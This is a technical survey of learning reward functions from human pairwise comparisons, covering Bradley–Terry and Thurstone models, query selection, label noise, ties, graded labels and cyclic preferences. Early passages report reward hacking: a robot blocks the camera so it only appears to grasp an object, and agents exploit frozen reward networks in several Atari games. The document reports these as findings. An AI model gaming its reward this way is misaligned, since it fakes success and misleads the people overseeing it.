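All these tasks already had a reward function, but the researchers also tried three behaviours that had none, and did the labelling themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries, using less than an hour of human time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 queries. In Enduro, a car learned to stay level with the other cars for much of the time from about 1,300 queries. OpenAI judged the backflip learned from queries much more elegant than one trained with a reward function that took two hours to write by hand.

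The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reward networks had learned what the judges approved of, and the judges could not see depth. Adding thick white lines to the scene fixed this particular problem.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

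### What happens when a part is missing

To find out which parts mattered, they removed one part at a time and trained on labels from the program. They used 700 labels and five runs for each robot task, and 5,500 labels and three runs for each Atari game.

Collecting all the labels at the start of training seriously hurt performance. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips came from an unskilled agent, and the reward networks learned only part of the true reward from them. As the agent improved, it reached situations the labels did not cover.

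Ibarz and colleagues found that even a well-trained reward network is unsafe to use without further updates. They froze reward networks from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour to which the network wrongly assigned high reward. When labelling continued during training, the judge saw such behaviour as soon as it became common, and the agents did not persistently exploit the network. This is good evidence for continued labelling, at least in games where a judge can recognise the bad behaviour in a clip of under two seconds.

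In the robot tasks, judges would have had to compare many more single frames than clips to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, judges spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range.

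Another experiment trained the network to predict each segment's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, even though a total contains more information, probably because rewards there vary widely in size, which makes the totals hard to fit. In Atari, where the researchers clipped rewards so that mostly the sign mattered, neither approach was consistently better.

In some tasks, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random selection, and because the ensemble also slowed training, they dropped it.

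### Choosing better queries: work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on robots and control has largely kept the 2017 loop and loss but changed which pairs the judge sees. One explanation for the early disappointment is that reward networks are often unsure about the same pairs that a judge can't tell apart. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that barely moves. Its method first keeps the pairs with the most movement, then picks from those the pairs in which the robot's hand moves in different directions. In a simulated door-locking task, it reached nearly 100 per cent success with 250 labels, while the methods it was compared with needed 1,000 or more. Part of the gain came from a second component, which sends the agent towards rarely visited states that resemble preferred ones. The labels came from a program that never makes mistakes, so the experiment could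 not show whether the chosen pairs are also easier for people to judge.

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, instead of people to judge pairs of images. When two images came from almost the same moment of a demonstration, the models gave no answer 76 per cent of the time, and only 62 per cent of the answers they did give were right. For images far apart, they gave no answer 28 per cent of the time, and their answers were almost always right. SPEAR trains a small network to predict whether the model will answer, and multiplies that probability by the information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function. With an ensemble, one can estimate the gain as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a gain of 0.693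 − 0.448 = 0.245, and three predictions of 0.5 have a gain of zero.

| How the system chose pairs | Final success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|
| At random | 14.0% |
| Information gain only | 21.0% |
| Predicted chance of an answer only | 69.7% |
| Both, multiplied | 80.7% |

The judge in this comparison was a program that imitated the models' average error and refusal rates. Results varied widely between runs, so the difference between the last two rows is uncertain, but both are far from the first two. Most of the benefit came from asking questions that the judge could answer. Wu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm from scratch on three tasks, though a person still had to put the objects back after every attempt. Each task took 500 to 720 comparisons, about as many as the simulated robots needed in 2017.

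The case for selecting queries cleverly is weaker when the judge always answers. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward network on 12 simulated control tasks, with only 60 queries each. Of the three selection rules they tested, including the disagreement rule from 2017, only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five. Even information gain was clearly better than random choice in a formal test for only three of the five, which did not include their own method. The agents trained on the resulting rewards were about equally good. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) learn a separate reward function for each of several judges. They tried a selection rule based on entropy, found only a modest gain and kept random selection.

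Choosing questions carefully is more useful when the reward function has few unknowns and the judge will answer only a handful of questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot arm's distance from a laptop. Their robot first watches demonstrations to work out which features the person neglected, then asks about those. In simulation, the best-ranked movements after five queries had 13 per cent higher reward than with standard information gain. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature the robot was unsure about also helped. Giving this hint for too long has a drawback, because answers about one feature do not show how to weigh it against the others. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) also designs new environments in which to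 ask questions. With ten simulated users, its method recovered the true reward within 15 rounds.

Other researchers try to make labels easier to collect. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) takes most labels from a model that matches images to a written description of the task, and reserves the more expensive judge for selected pairs. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose pairs in batches so that several people can label in parallel, and prove bounds on how far the resulting policy falls short of optimal.

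Many of these gains in efficiency come from experiments with simulated judges. In their main experiments, for instance, Zhou and Biyik generated the labels from the same Bradley–Terry model that their networks then fitted, with a small share of the labels reversed. With labels from crowdsourced human judges, none of the five methods predicted the choices well. Zhou and Biyik attributed this to differences between the judges' preferences.

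## From a difference in scores to a probability

A simulated judge built on the Bradley–Terry model picks the lower-scored segment with the probability given by the logistic curve, but real people may pick it more or less often. The logistic curve follows from one assumption about the noise in people's judgements, and other assumptions produce different curves.

### Where the two curves come from

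Suppose a judge who looks at a segment with true score s perceives a score of s + ε, where ε is a random error, and picks the segment with the higher perceived score. In Thurstone's model, the errors are normal. If each error has a standard deviation of 1/√2, the difference between two independent errors is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = Φ(s₁ − s₂)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

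The logistic curve comes from errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. A Gumbel error is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Let πᵢ = exp(sᵢ) be the worth of segment i. Its perceived score is then below x with probability exp(−πᵢe^(−x)). The first segment wins if its perceived score takes some value x and the other's falls below x, so we multiply the density of the one by the probability of the other and integrate over x:

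P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = ∫ π₁e^(−x) exp(−π₁e^(−x)) × exp(−π₂e^(−x)) dx

= π₁ / (π₁ + π₂) × ∫ (π₁ + π₂)e^(−x) exp(−(π₁ + π₂)e^(−x)) dx

The last integral covers the whole density of a Gumbel variable, so it equals 1. That leaves π₁ / (π₁ + π₂), which is logistic(s₁ − s₂). With more than two options, the same steps show that the probability of choosing an option is its worth divided by the sum of all the worths, which is Luce's choice rule.

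Hamilton and colleagues recount a psychological rationale that Thompson and Singh proposed for both distributions in 1967. In this account, a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the judge averages them, the sensation is approximately normally distributed. If only the strongest one counts, the sensation follows a Gumbel distribution for most common kinds of stimulus. A judge who weighs a whole clip would therefore fit Thurstone's model, and one who reacts to its most striking moment would fit Bradley and Terry's.

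The noise can also come from differences between people. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that each judge is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias towards or against each item, so the only randomness is in who answers. Under this assumption, a judge who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer both times, whereas Thurstone's judge might not. A data set with one label per pair cannot distinguish these two sources of noise.

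Under either curve, every segment has one true score for all judges, and the errors have the same spread for every pair. Judges are therefore just as reliable on two segments showing the same manoeuvre as on two with nothing in common, as long as the difference in scores is the same.

The logistic and normal curves give different predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose A beats B, and B beats C, each 75 per cent of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1. On the logistic curve these odds multiply, so A should beat C at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent of the time. The normal curve gives 91 per cent. Few data sets could reveal such a small difference, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar. But if both known probabilities are 95 per cent, the logistic curve predicts that C beats A once in 362 comparisons, and the normal curve about once in 2,000.

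### Temperature

Many papers divide the difference in scores by a number T, called the temperature:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic((s₁ − s₂) / T)

The temperature T is the width of the Gumbel errors. When two scores differ by 2, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option is 0.622 at T = 4, 0.881 at T = 1 and 0.982 at T = 0.5. The curve approaches a step as T approaches zero, and the probability approaches 0.5 for any difference in scores as T grows.

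If the scores are free to take any value, the labels cannot determine T, because doubling both T and every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore usually set T to 1 and fit only the scores. The choice of T matters only when something else constrains the scale of the scores, such as a penalty on large weights or a reward function known in advance.

### What a contradictory label costs

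If a candidate reward function scores one segment 5 points above another and the judge picks the lower-scored one, the loss on that label is about 5.0 under the logistic link and about 15.1 under the standard normal link. Part of this gap comes from a difference in scale. The standard normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1, while the difference between two Gumbel errors, which is logistic, has a standard deviation of about 1.81. The last column of the table widens the normal curve to match.

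| Difference in scores that the label contradicts | Logistic | Standard normal | Normal, widened to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.84 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 3.78 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 6.61 | 3.01 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 15.06 | 5.84 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 53.23 | 17.85 |

Up to a difference of 3, the logistic and widened normal links are almost interchangeable. Beyond that, if a label contradicts the scores, the logistic loss grows in proportion to the difference, while the normal loss eventually grows with its square. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the difference never exceeds 1 in size for a single label. Under the standard normal link, it is 5.2 at a difference of 5 and keeps rising, so a few careless answers about obvious pairs can shift the whole reward function towards them. Assuming a fixed rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, caps the loss under either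 link.

A wrong link also distorts the scores. In simulations for *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), the Bradley–Terry estimate of one score was off by more than 0.16 on average when the noise was standard normal, while an estimator that made no assumption about the shape of the noise had almost no bias. The results were similar when the noise was logistic but narrower than the model assumed. In that case the bias doesn't harm prediction, because multiplying all the scores by the same factor gives the right probability for every pair. When the noise matched the Bradley–Terry model's assumption, the Bradley–Terry estimates were usually less biased than the other estimator's.

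The curve can also be learned from the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) keeps one score per item but requires only that the probability never falls as the difference in scores grows. Once the comparisons are sorted by that difference, an algorithm averages neighbouring values wherever the winning rate drops, until the drop disappears.

### When the labels fit perfectly

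If the labels never contradict each other, training pushes the learned rewards apart without limit, as in the coin example. Suppose there is only one comparison, and the preferred segment's score is higher by d. The loss is 0.313 at d = 1, 0.007 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10. It keeps falling as d grows, so no finite d minimises it.

Lester Ford worked out in 1957 when the best-fitting scores are finite in a table with one adjustable score per item. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) states the condition in terms of teams and games. The scores are all finite if and only if the teams cannot be divided into two groups, A and B, such that A won every game between the groups. Suppose one team beats both its rivals every time, while the rivals split their own games. The unbeaten team's score goes to infinity, and the rivals get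 equal scores. If the unbeaten team had lost even one game, every score would be finite. The condition also fails if the teams can be divided into two groups that never played each other, because the data then contain no information about how one group compares with the other.

Butler and Whelan recommend finding the affected games first, setting their probabilities to 0 or 1, and fitting the remaining scores in the usual way. This works for a league table, but a reward function has to give every segment a finite number.

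For a neural network, the corresponding condition is that some setting of the weights scores the preferred segment higher in every labelled pair. Multiplying the output layer by a constant above 1 then lowers the loss on every label. Sun and colleagues point out that data for training language models typically contain N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response appears once. With only one label per response, a large network can often fit every label, including the mistaken ones, and so meet the condition. Rawat mentions a loss by Azar and colleagues that changes the link to avoid some of this overfitting in language models.

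The size of the learned differences then depends on choices the labels have no bearing on. One is when to stop. If gradient descent adjusts the lead directly with a step size of 1, the lead is about 4.6 after 100 steps and 9.2 after 10,000. Another is the strength of the regularisation. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)d² to the loss creates a finite minimum, but its position depends on λ:

| Penalty λ | Best-fitting lead | Predicted probability of the same choice |
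|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% |

All three rows describe the same single label.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Changing the link function does not help, because with any increasing function that gives a probability of one half to equal scores, the preferred item must have the higher score, and no set of scores can satisfy this for all three pairs.

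If each preference holds 60 per cent of the time and each pair has equally many labels, the best fit is again three equal scores. This is because the best fit makes each item's expected number of wins equal its observed number, and each item wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with one rival and 40 per cent with the other, which makes half overall. The model uses only these win totals, so it would fit the same scores if the circle ran the other way or if every judge tossed a coin. Its loss is 0.693 per label, while the true probabilities would give 0.673. Over 1,000 labels, this gap of 0.020 typically makes the data more than 500 million times as likely under the true probabilities as under the fitted model, though it looks negligible on a training curve.

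*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) points out that when judges disagree, their average preferences can form such a circle even if each judge's own preferences are transitive. If one judge ranks the items A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when the preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time. Each has log-odds of 1, so the model predicts log-odds of 2 for A over C, or 88 per cent. If judges prefer A to C only 62 per cent of the time (log-odds of 0.5), the ranking A, B, C is still correct, but no three scores reproduce the probabilities. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split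 such data into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Here the transitive part has scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for A, B and C, and the cyclic part adds 0.5 to the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A.

### Models that score a pair

The most direct way to represent circular preferences is to give a network both items and have it output the probability that the first wins. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two drawbacks. The output depends on the order of the items, even after training on shuffled pairs, and comparing K candidates takes about K² evaluations, while a reward model needs only K. For 500 candidates, the pair model needs 124,750 evaluations even if it evaluates each pair in only one order.

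Their own model gives each item a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version, item i has two coordinates, xᵢ and yᵢ, and the log-odds of preferring i to j are

xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

Swapping the items reverses the sign of the formula's result, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If y is 1 for every item, the formula reduces to xᵢ − xⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If A, B and C lie on a circle of radius 0.684 around the origin, 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.405, or a probability of 60 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.673. The full model adds up several such planes, weighted according to the prompt, the text that the language model is answering. With enough planes it can reproduce any pattern of pairwise preferences, and it still evaluates each candidate only once.

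Zhang and colleagues tested their model on four artificial data sets in which the preferred quality of a response ran in a circle, for example from honesty to truthfulness to helpfulness and back to honesty. Their model predicted 100 per cent of the preferences in all four, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50 and 63 per cent. A ranking of three options can match at most two of the three preferences in a circle, so the Bradley–Terry model was in most cases close to the best it could do. Since the researchers built the circles themselves, the experiment shows that their model can represent circular preferences, but not how often people have them.

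On RewardBench, a set of ordinary comparisons, the vector model raised accuracy from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent when built on a small language model, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent when built on a larger one. Language models trained with it won more often against a reference model, but they also wrote longer answers. After three rounds of training, their win rate corrected for length was lower than with a Bradley–Terry reward in every setting tested.

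When preferences form a circle, a policy also has no best item to aim at. Zhang and colleagues replace the goal of maximising the reward with that of doing well against an opponent, usually an earlier version of the policy. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a two-player zero-sum game. In the example, a policy that always produces A loses 60 per cent of the time to one that always produces C. The solution is a policy that picks each item a third of the time, which wins half its comparisons against any opponent. For a robot, a further difficulty is that a comparison score for two whole segments does not determine the reward for a single step. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) models the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences explicitly, as Singh and Davidov do.

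### Whether the order is enough

Doubts about the Bradley–Terry model lead Sun and colleagues to a different conclusion, that the learned scores only need to rank responses as the true scores would. They call this property order consistency. A common use of a reward model is to pick the best of several responses, and any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves that choice unchanged. For this use, neither the exact probabilities nor the link that produced them matters. Sun and colleagues assume only that a true score exists and that judges get more reliable as the true difference grows. Both the logistic and the normal links satisfy the second assumption.

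This allows a simpler method, which splits each labelled pair, marks the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains any standard classifier to predict the mark from a single response. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. They estimate how likely a response is to beat a random opponent. If all responses face the same mix of opponents, this preserves the order of their true scores but changes the spacing. For example, if three responses have true scores of 0, 1 and 5, and opponents come equally often from the same three scores, the log-odds of winning are −1.05, −0.34 and 1.55. The gap between the first two responses shrinks from 1 to 0.72, and the gap between the last two shrinks from 4 to 1.89. A response that met only weak opponents would get too high a reward.

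Sun and colleagues also prove that if a model rarely disagrees with the judges, it also rarely disagrees with the true order, but the conditions are strict. At a tolerance of 5 per cent, the judges must be right at least 97 per cent of the time on nearly every pair, and the proof then guarantees a little under 80 per cent agreement with the true order. The paper's experiments support its argument more strongly than this proof does.

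The researchers did more than 12,000 runs, covering every combination of six language models, two data sets (one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness), three ways of choosing pairs, six levels of label noise, four amounts of data, three types of reward model and five random seeds. The reward models were a Bradley–Terry network, a classifier with the same kind of network, and a classifier made of decision trees. All three took fixed numerical summaries of the responses as input, so each run needed little compute. An existing reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers added noise so that between 5 and 38 per cent of the labels were wrong. To test a reward model, they generated 500 responses to each prompt, picked the one it rated highest, and scored that response with the model that had supplied the labels.

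The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry network, and their results declined less as the labels got noisier, but the Bradley–Terry network did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. At a fixed, fairly high level of noise, the classifiers did better with every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the results, mainly when the responses to any one prompt were of similar quality.

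This is good evidence that a classifier can choose well from a list. The judge was a program that gave each response a single score, so the labels contained no cyclic preferences. Picking one response out of 500 depends only on which score is highest, so the test could not have revealed any harm from distorted differences between scores. Sun and colleagues chose this test partly because training a new policy for each of the 12,000 set-ups would have taken too much computation.

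### When the size of a difference matters

Many optimisers, such as an agent that adds up rewards over time, use more than the order of the rewards. In the grid world without discounting, the far destination worth 50 beat the near one worth 20 by a return of 41 to 19. Lowering the 50 to 25 preserves the order of all the rewards, but the return from the far destination falls to 16, so the vehicle should go to the near one. The sizes of the rewards also matter when outcomes are uncertain. A sure reward of 20 is worse than an even chance of 50 or −1, which averages 24.5, but better than an even chance of 25 or −1, which averages 12.

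Language models usually train with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy under this penalty, as Rawat shows, gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with λ = 1. If their rewards differ by 1, the trained policy produces the better one 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 4, 98 per cent. Changing λ can undo a uniform stretching of the rewards, but it cannot undo the uneven compression that the classifier produces.

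The sizes of the differences in scores also settle trade-offs between prompts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt with a model that improves the style on two. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that sees only which response won can always find the best model, because the same labels are compatible with different trade-offs.

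The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a score difference from how consistently people choose one text over another, and Whitfill and Slocum argue that consistency is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model assigns both improvements about the same value. Large differences are also the hardest to measure, because the logistic curve flattens as the difference grows. At a difference of 5, a small error in the estimated probability produces an error about 150 times as large in the estimated difference.

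Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which took 6 to 10 per cent longer than plain comparisons. Reward differences trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than differences learned from choices alone. The comparison favours their method, since the amounts were also the target, but it shows that choices alone missed much of the information in the amounts. They also argue against Bradley–Terry on the grounds that the amounts do not follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence, because the model makes that assumption about the noise on a given pair, and their distribution mixes many pairs with different true differences.

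*GOPO* (2026) changes the optimiser instead. It starts from the premise that learned reward sizes are noisy and poorly calibrated, so it trains the policy on the ranks of the responses. This removes meaningless differences in reward size, but also meaningful ones. For example, the top-ranked response to a prompt gets the same credit whether it corrected a spelling mistake or a wrong dose of medicine.

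A reward model's results at picking the best response from a list do not always carry over to training a policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reward models both ways in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, using prompts unlike those in the training data. One existing type of reward model improved the policy during training, but its choices from the list got worse as the number of candidates grew towards 405. Another did modestly well at choosing from the list but made the trained policy worse. Distorted score differences are only one possible cause, since a policy in training can also find responses that no list of samples would contain.

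## Errors, ties and disagreement in the labels

If one segment scores 6 points above another, the logistic curve predicts that a judge picks the worse one about once in 400 comparisons, but real judges probably make that mistake more often.

### A constant rate of careless answers

The 10 per cent of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed changes the preference model's probability P to

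P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

P′ cannot fall below 0.05, so a single label adds at most −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. The allowance has an even larger effect on the force with which a label pushes the two scores apart. Without it, the force is 1 − P, where P is the probability of the judge's choice. With it, the force is

0.9P(1 − P) / (0.9P + 0.05)

For a label that contradicts a gap of 6, the force is about 0.04 instead of 0.998. It peaks at 0.63, when the contradicted gap is about 1.5. In effect, labels that contradict a small gap count as evidence about the reward, while those that contradict a very large gap count as labeling errors. The drawback is that a correct label barely changes a network that is confident and wrong.

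Label smoothing is a common alternative that changes the target instead of the model. It leaves P alone and replaces the label (1, 0) with, for example, (0.95, 0.05). The two methods look similar but do different things:

| Method | Loss if the label contradicts a gap of 6 | Force | Loss if the label agrees with a gap of 6 | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 6.00 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
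| 10% random answers | 2.95 | 0.043 | 0.054 | 0.002 |
| Label smoothing | 5.70 | 0.948 | 0.302 | −0.048 |

Smoothing hardly weakens a contradictory label, but it stops the scores from moving apart indefinitely when the labels are consistent, because the gradient reverses once the gap between them exceeds 2.94. With the 10 per cent allowance, the gap can still grow indefinitely.

The two methods move the fitted gap in opposite directions on a pair that many judges have seen. Suppose 80 per cent of them choose the first segment. The plain loss gives a gap of 1.39. If a tenth of the answers were coin tosses, the attentive judges must have preferred the first segment 83 per cent of the time, so the gap rises to 1.61. Smoothing lowers the target to 77 per cent and the gap to 1.21.

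A constant error rate is a simplification, because complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes. The logistic curve already accounts for part of this, since it makes labels less predictable when two responses have similar rewards. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also lets the probability of a reversed label depend on the content of the pair. That is more realistic, but labels provide less information about the reward when the model can more freely treat them as errors.

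### What wrong labels do to training

Ibarz and colleagues found that their human judges made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. The 2017 assumption that 10 per cent of labels are random implies an error rate of 5 per cent on obvious pairs, the low end of that range, because half of the random labels are right by chance. They also trained agents on labels from a program with various error rates. Rates of 5 to 10 per cent had little effect in most Atari games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most labels carry little information.

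Using B-Pref's simulated judges, Lee and colleagues found that existing algorithms often performed poorly when the judge gave wrong labels, and that the best design choices varied from task to task.

Later work on language models helps explain how a reward model can appear to work well when some of its training labels are wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped a random share of the labels in a public data set of chatbot comparisons. Swapping 10 per cent lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in reward between the chosen and the rejected answer shrank much faster. For one model it halved when 16 per cent of the labels were swapped, and for another when 33 per cent were swapped.

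Randomly reversed labels would produce this pattern. If P is the true probability that judges prefer the first option and a share f of the labels is reversed, they appear to prefer it with probability (1 − 2f)P + f. A true reward gap of 2 then looks like 1.42 at f = 0.1 and 0.63 at f = 0.3. The better option stays ahead until f reaches one half, so with enough data the model still learns the correct ranking, but with smaller differences in reward. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor way to detect bad labels. More data cannot fix a mistake that all the judges share, such as misjudging depth in OpenAI's grasping task.

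Another approach is to try to identify the wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is reversed and corrects the training signal accordingly. In a test with 20 per cent of the labels reversed, the average estimate was 0.47 for reversed pairs and 0.20 for the others. The estimates overlapped considerably, so this kind of correction will also weaken some correct labels.

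### Ties

The 2017 system labelled ties (0.5, 0.5). They were fairly common in the Atari games, where often neither clip showed a point being scored. Christiano and colleagues considered ties informative as long as there were not too many.

Many ties raise the lowest possible loss, and Ibarz and colleagues compared their reward networks with this minimum. In Montezuma's Revenge, which had many ties, the loss stayed fairly close to it. In Enduro the loss was more than four times the minimum, yet the agent played well. The score in Enduro rises continuously with the car's speed, so the program often labeled one of two nearly identical clips as better. The network didn't learn these small differences, but it did learn that crashes are bad.

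Two old extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. In 1967 Rao and Kupper assumed that judges cannot perceive differences below a certain threshold and call them ties. With πᵢ = exp(sᵢ) as the worth of option i, and θ ≥ 1,

probability that i wins = πᵢ / (πᵢ + θπⱼ) = logistic(sᵢ − sⱼ − log θ)

and the probability of a tie is whatever the two wins leave over. Davidson's model of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

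probability that i wins = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

probability of a tie = 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + 2ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set θ = 3 and ν = 1, so that equally good options tie half the time. With these values and a true gap of 2, the models predict:

| | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Better option wins | 71.1% | 53.4% |
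| Tie | 24.6% | 39.3% |
| Worse option wins | 4.3% | 7.2% |
| Bradley–Terry gap if ties count as half a vote each | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Bradley–Terry gap if ties are left out | 2.80 | 2.00 |

The last two rows show the result of fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to such data. Under Davidson's model, leaving out the ties gives the right gap, and the only loss is the discarded data. Counting them as half-votes halves every gap when ν = 1, which can be corrected by rescaling the rewards. Under Rao and Kupper's model, leaving out the ties exaggerates the gap, and counting them as half-votes shrinks it unevenly. Very small gaps shrink by a quarter, while a gap of 10 shrinks by only 5 per cent.

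Forcing judges to choose does not avoid the problem. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that judges who see a tie pick a side at random. On average this has the same effect as half-votes, and they derive how much it shrinks the estimated reward difference under Rao and Kupper's model. The reduction never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.51 for θ = 3, but the rewards of many pairs of chatbot answers differ by little more than that.

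People declare ties more often when options are close, as both models predict. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Among pairs of chatbots with nearly equal records, the median share of ties was 21 per cent, and the share fell as the gap between records grew.

The benefit of modelling ties in training is less certain. *RENEW* (2026) compared leaving ties out with labelling them 0.5 in three simulated environments and found small differences with no consistent pattern. Chen and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They found that adding near-tied pairs as if they had clear winners made translations and summaries worse. Labelling those pairs as ties under either extension avoided this decline and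 kept the trained model closer to its starting point. Liu and colleagues report larger gains from a tie model, but their tie labels came from other language models.

### Much better and slightly better

Judges can also say how much better one option is. Early methods fed such grades into the loss by hand. For Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, Meta tried subtracting a margin m from the difference in scores:

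loss = −log logistic(s₁ − s₂ − m)

with m = 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A stronger grade thus keeps pushing the scores apart for longer. Other teams multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, or replaced the label 1 with values such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that someone has to pick all these numbers by hand, and that no model of how judges choose a grade lies behind them.

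Their alternative is ordinal regression, which places thresholds ζ along the scale of score differences and learns them together with the rewards:

probability of grade k or lower = logistic(ζₖ − (s₁ − s₂))

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Rao and Kupper's model is the case with three grades and thresholds at ±log θ. Suppose there are five grades, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the first answer scores 1 point higher. The probabilities are then 26.9 per cent for "much better", 35.4 for "slightly better", 19.5 for "equal", 13.5 for "slightly worse" and 4.7 for "much worse". If the model can fit the data perfectly, the thresholds and scores grow without limit, as scores do in the Bradley–Terry model, so training needs a penalty on large thresholds.

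Afsharrad and colleagues compared this with the three older methods on two data sets with seven grades, using three language models and two benchmarks. Their main version had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations, and an older method did in 4. The main version was clearly better at predicting grades. Its predictions were within one grade on 73 per cent of 448 held-out comparisons, compared with 49 per cent for the best older method with thresholds fitted afterwards.

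They also report that when the model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap in scores was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. Part of that difference could be due to scale, since the penalty on thresholds also holds the scores down. The number of errors, which does not depend on scale, fell from 433 to 282.

### When judges disagree

OpenAI reported in 2022 that the labellers for its InstructGPT language models agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. If all labellers had the same preferences and made independent mistakes at a rate e, two of them would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², and 73 per cent agreement would imply that each is wrong 16 per cent of the time. But the agreement rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes and 16 per cent of labellers had the opposite preferences to the rest.

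The difference matters because pooled labels do not record how strongly each side feels. Suppose 60 per cent of judges prefer A to B by 1 point, 40 per cent prefer B to A by 5 points, and everyone always chooses the one they prefer. A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives A a higher reward than B, by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. But the average preference favours B, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points.

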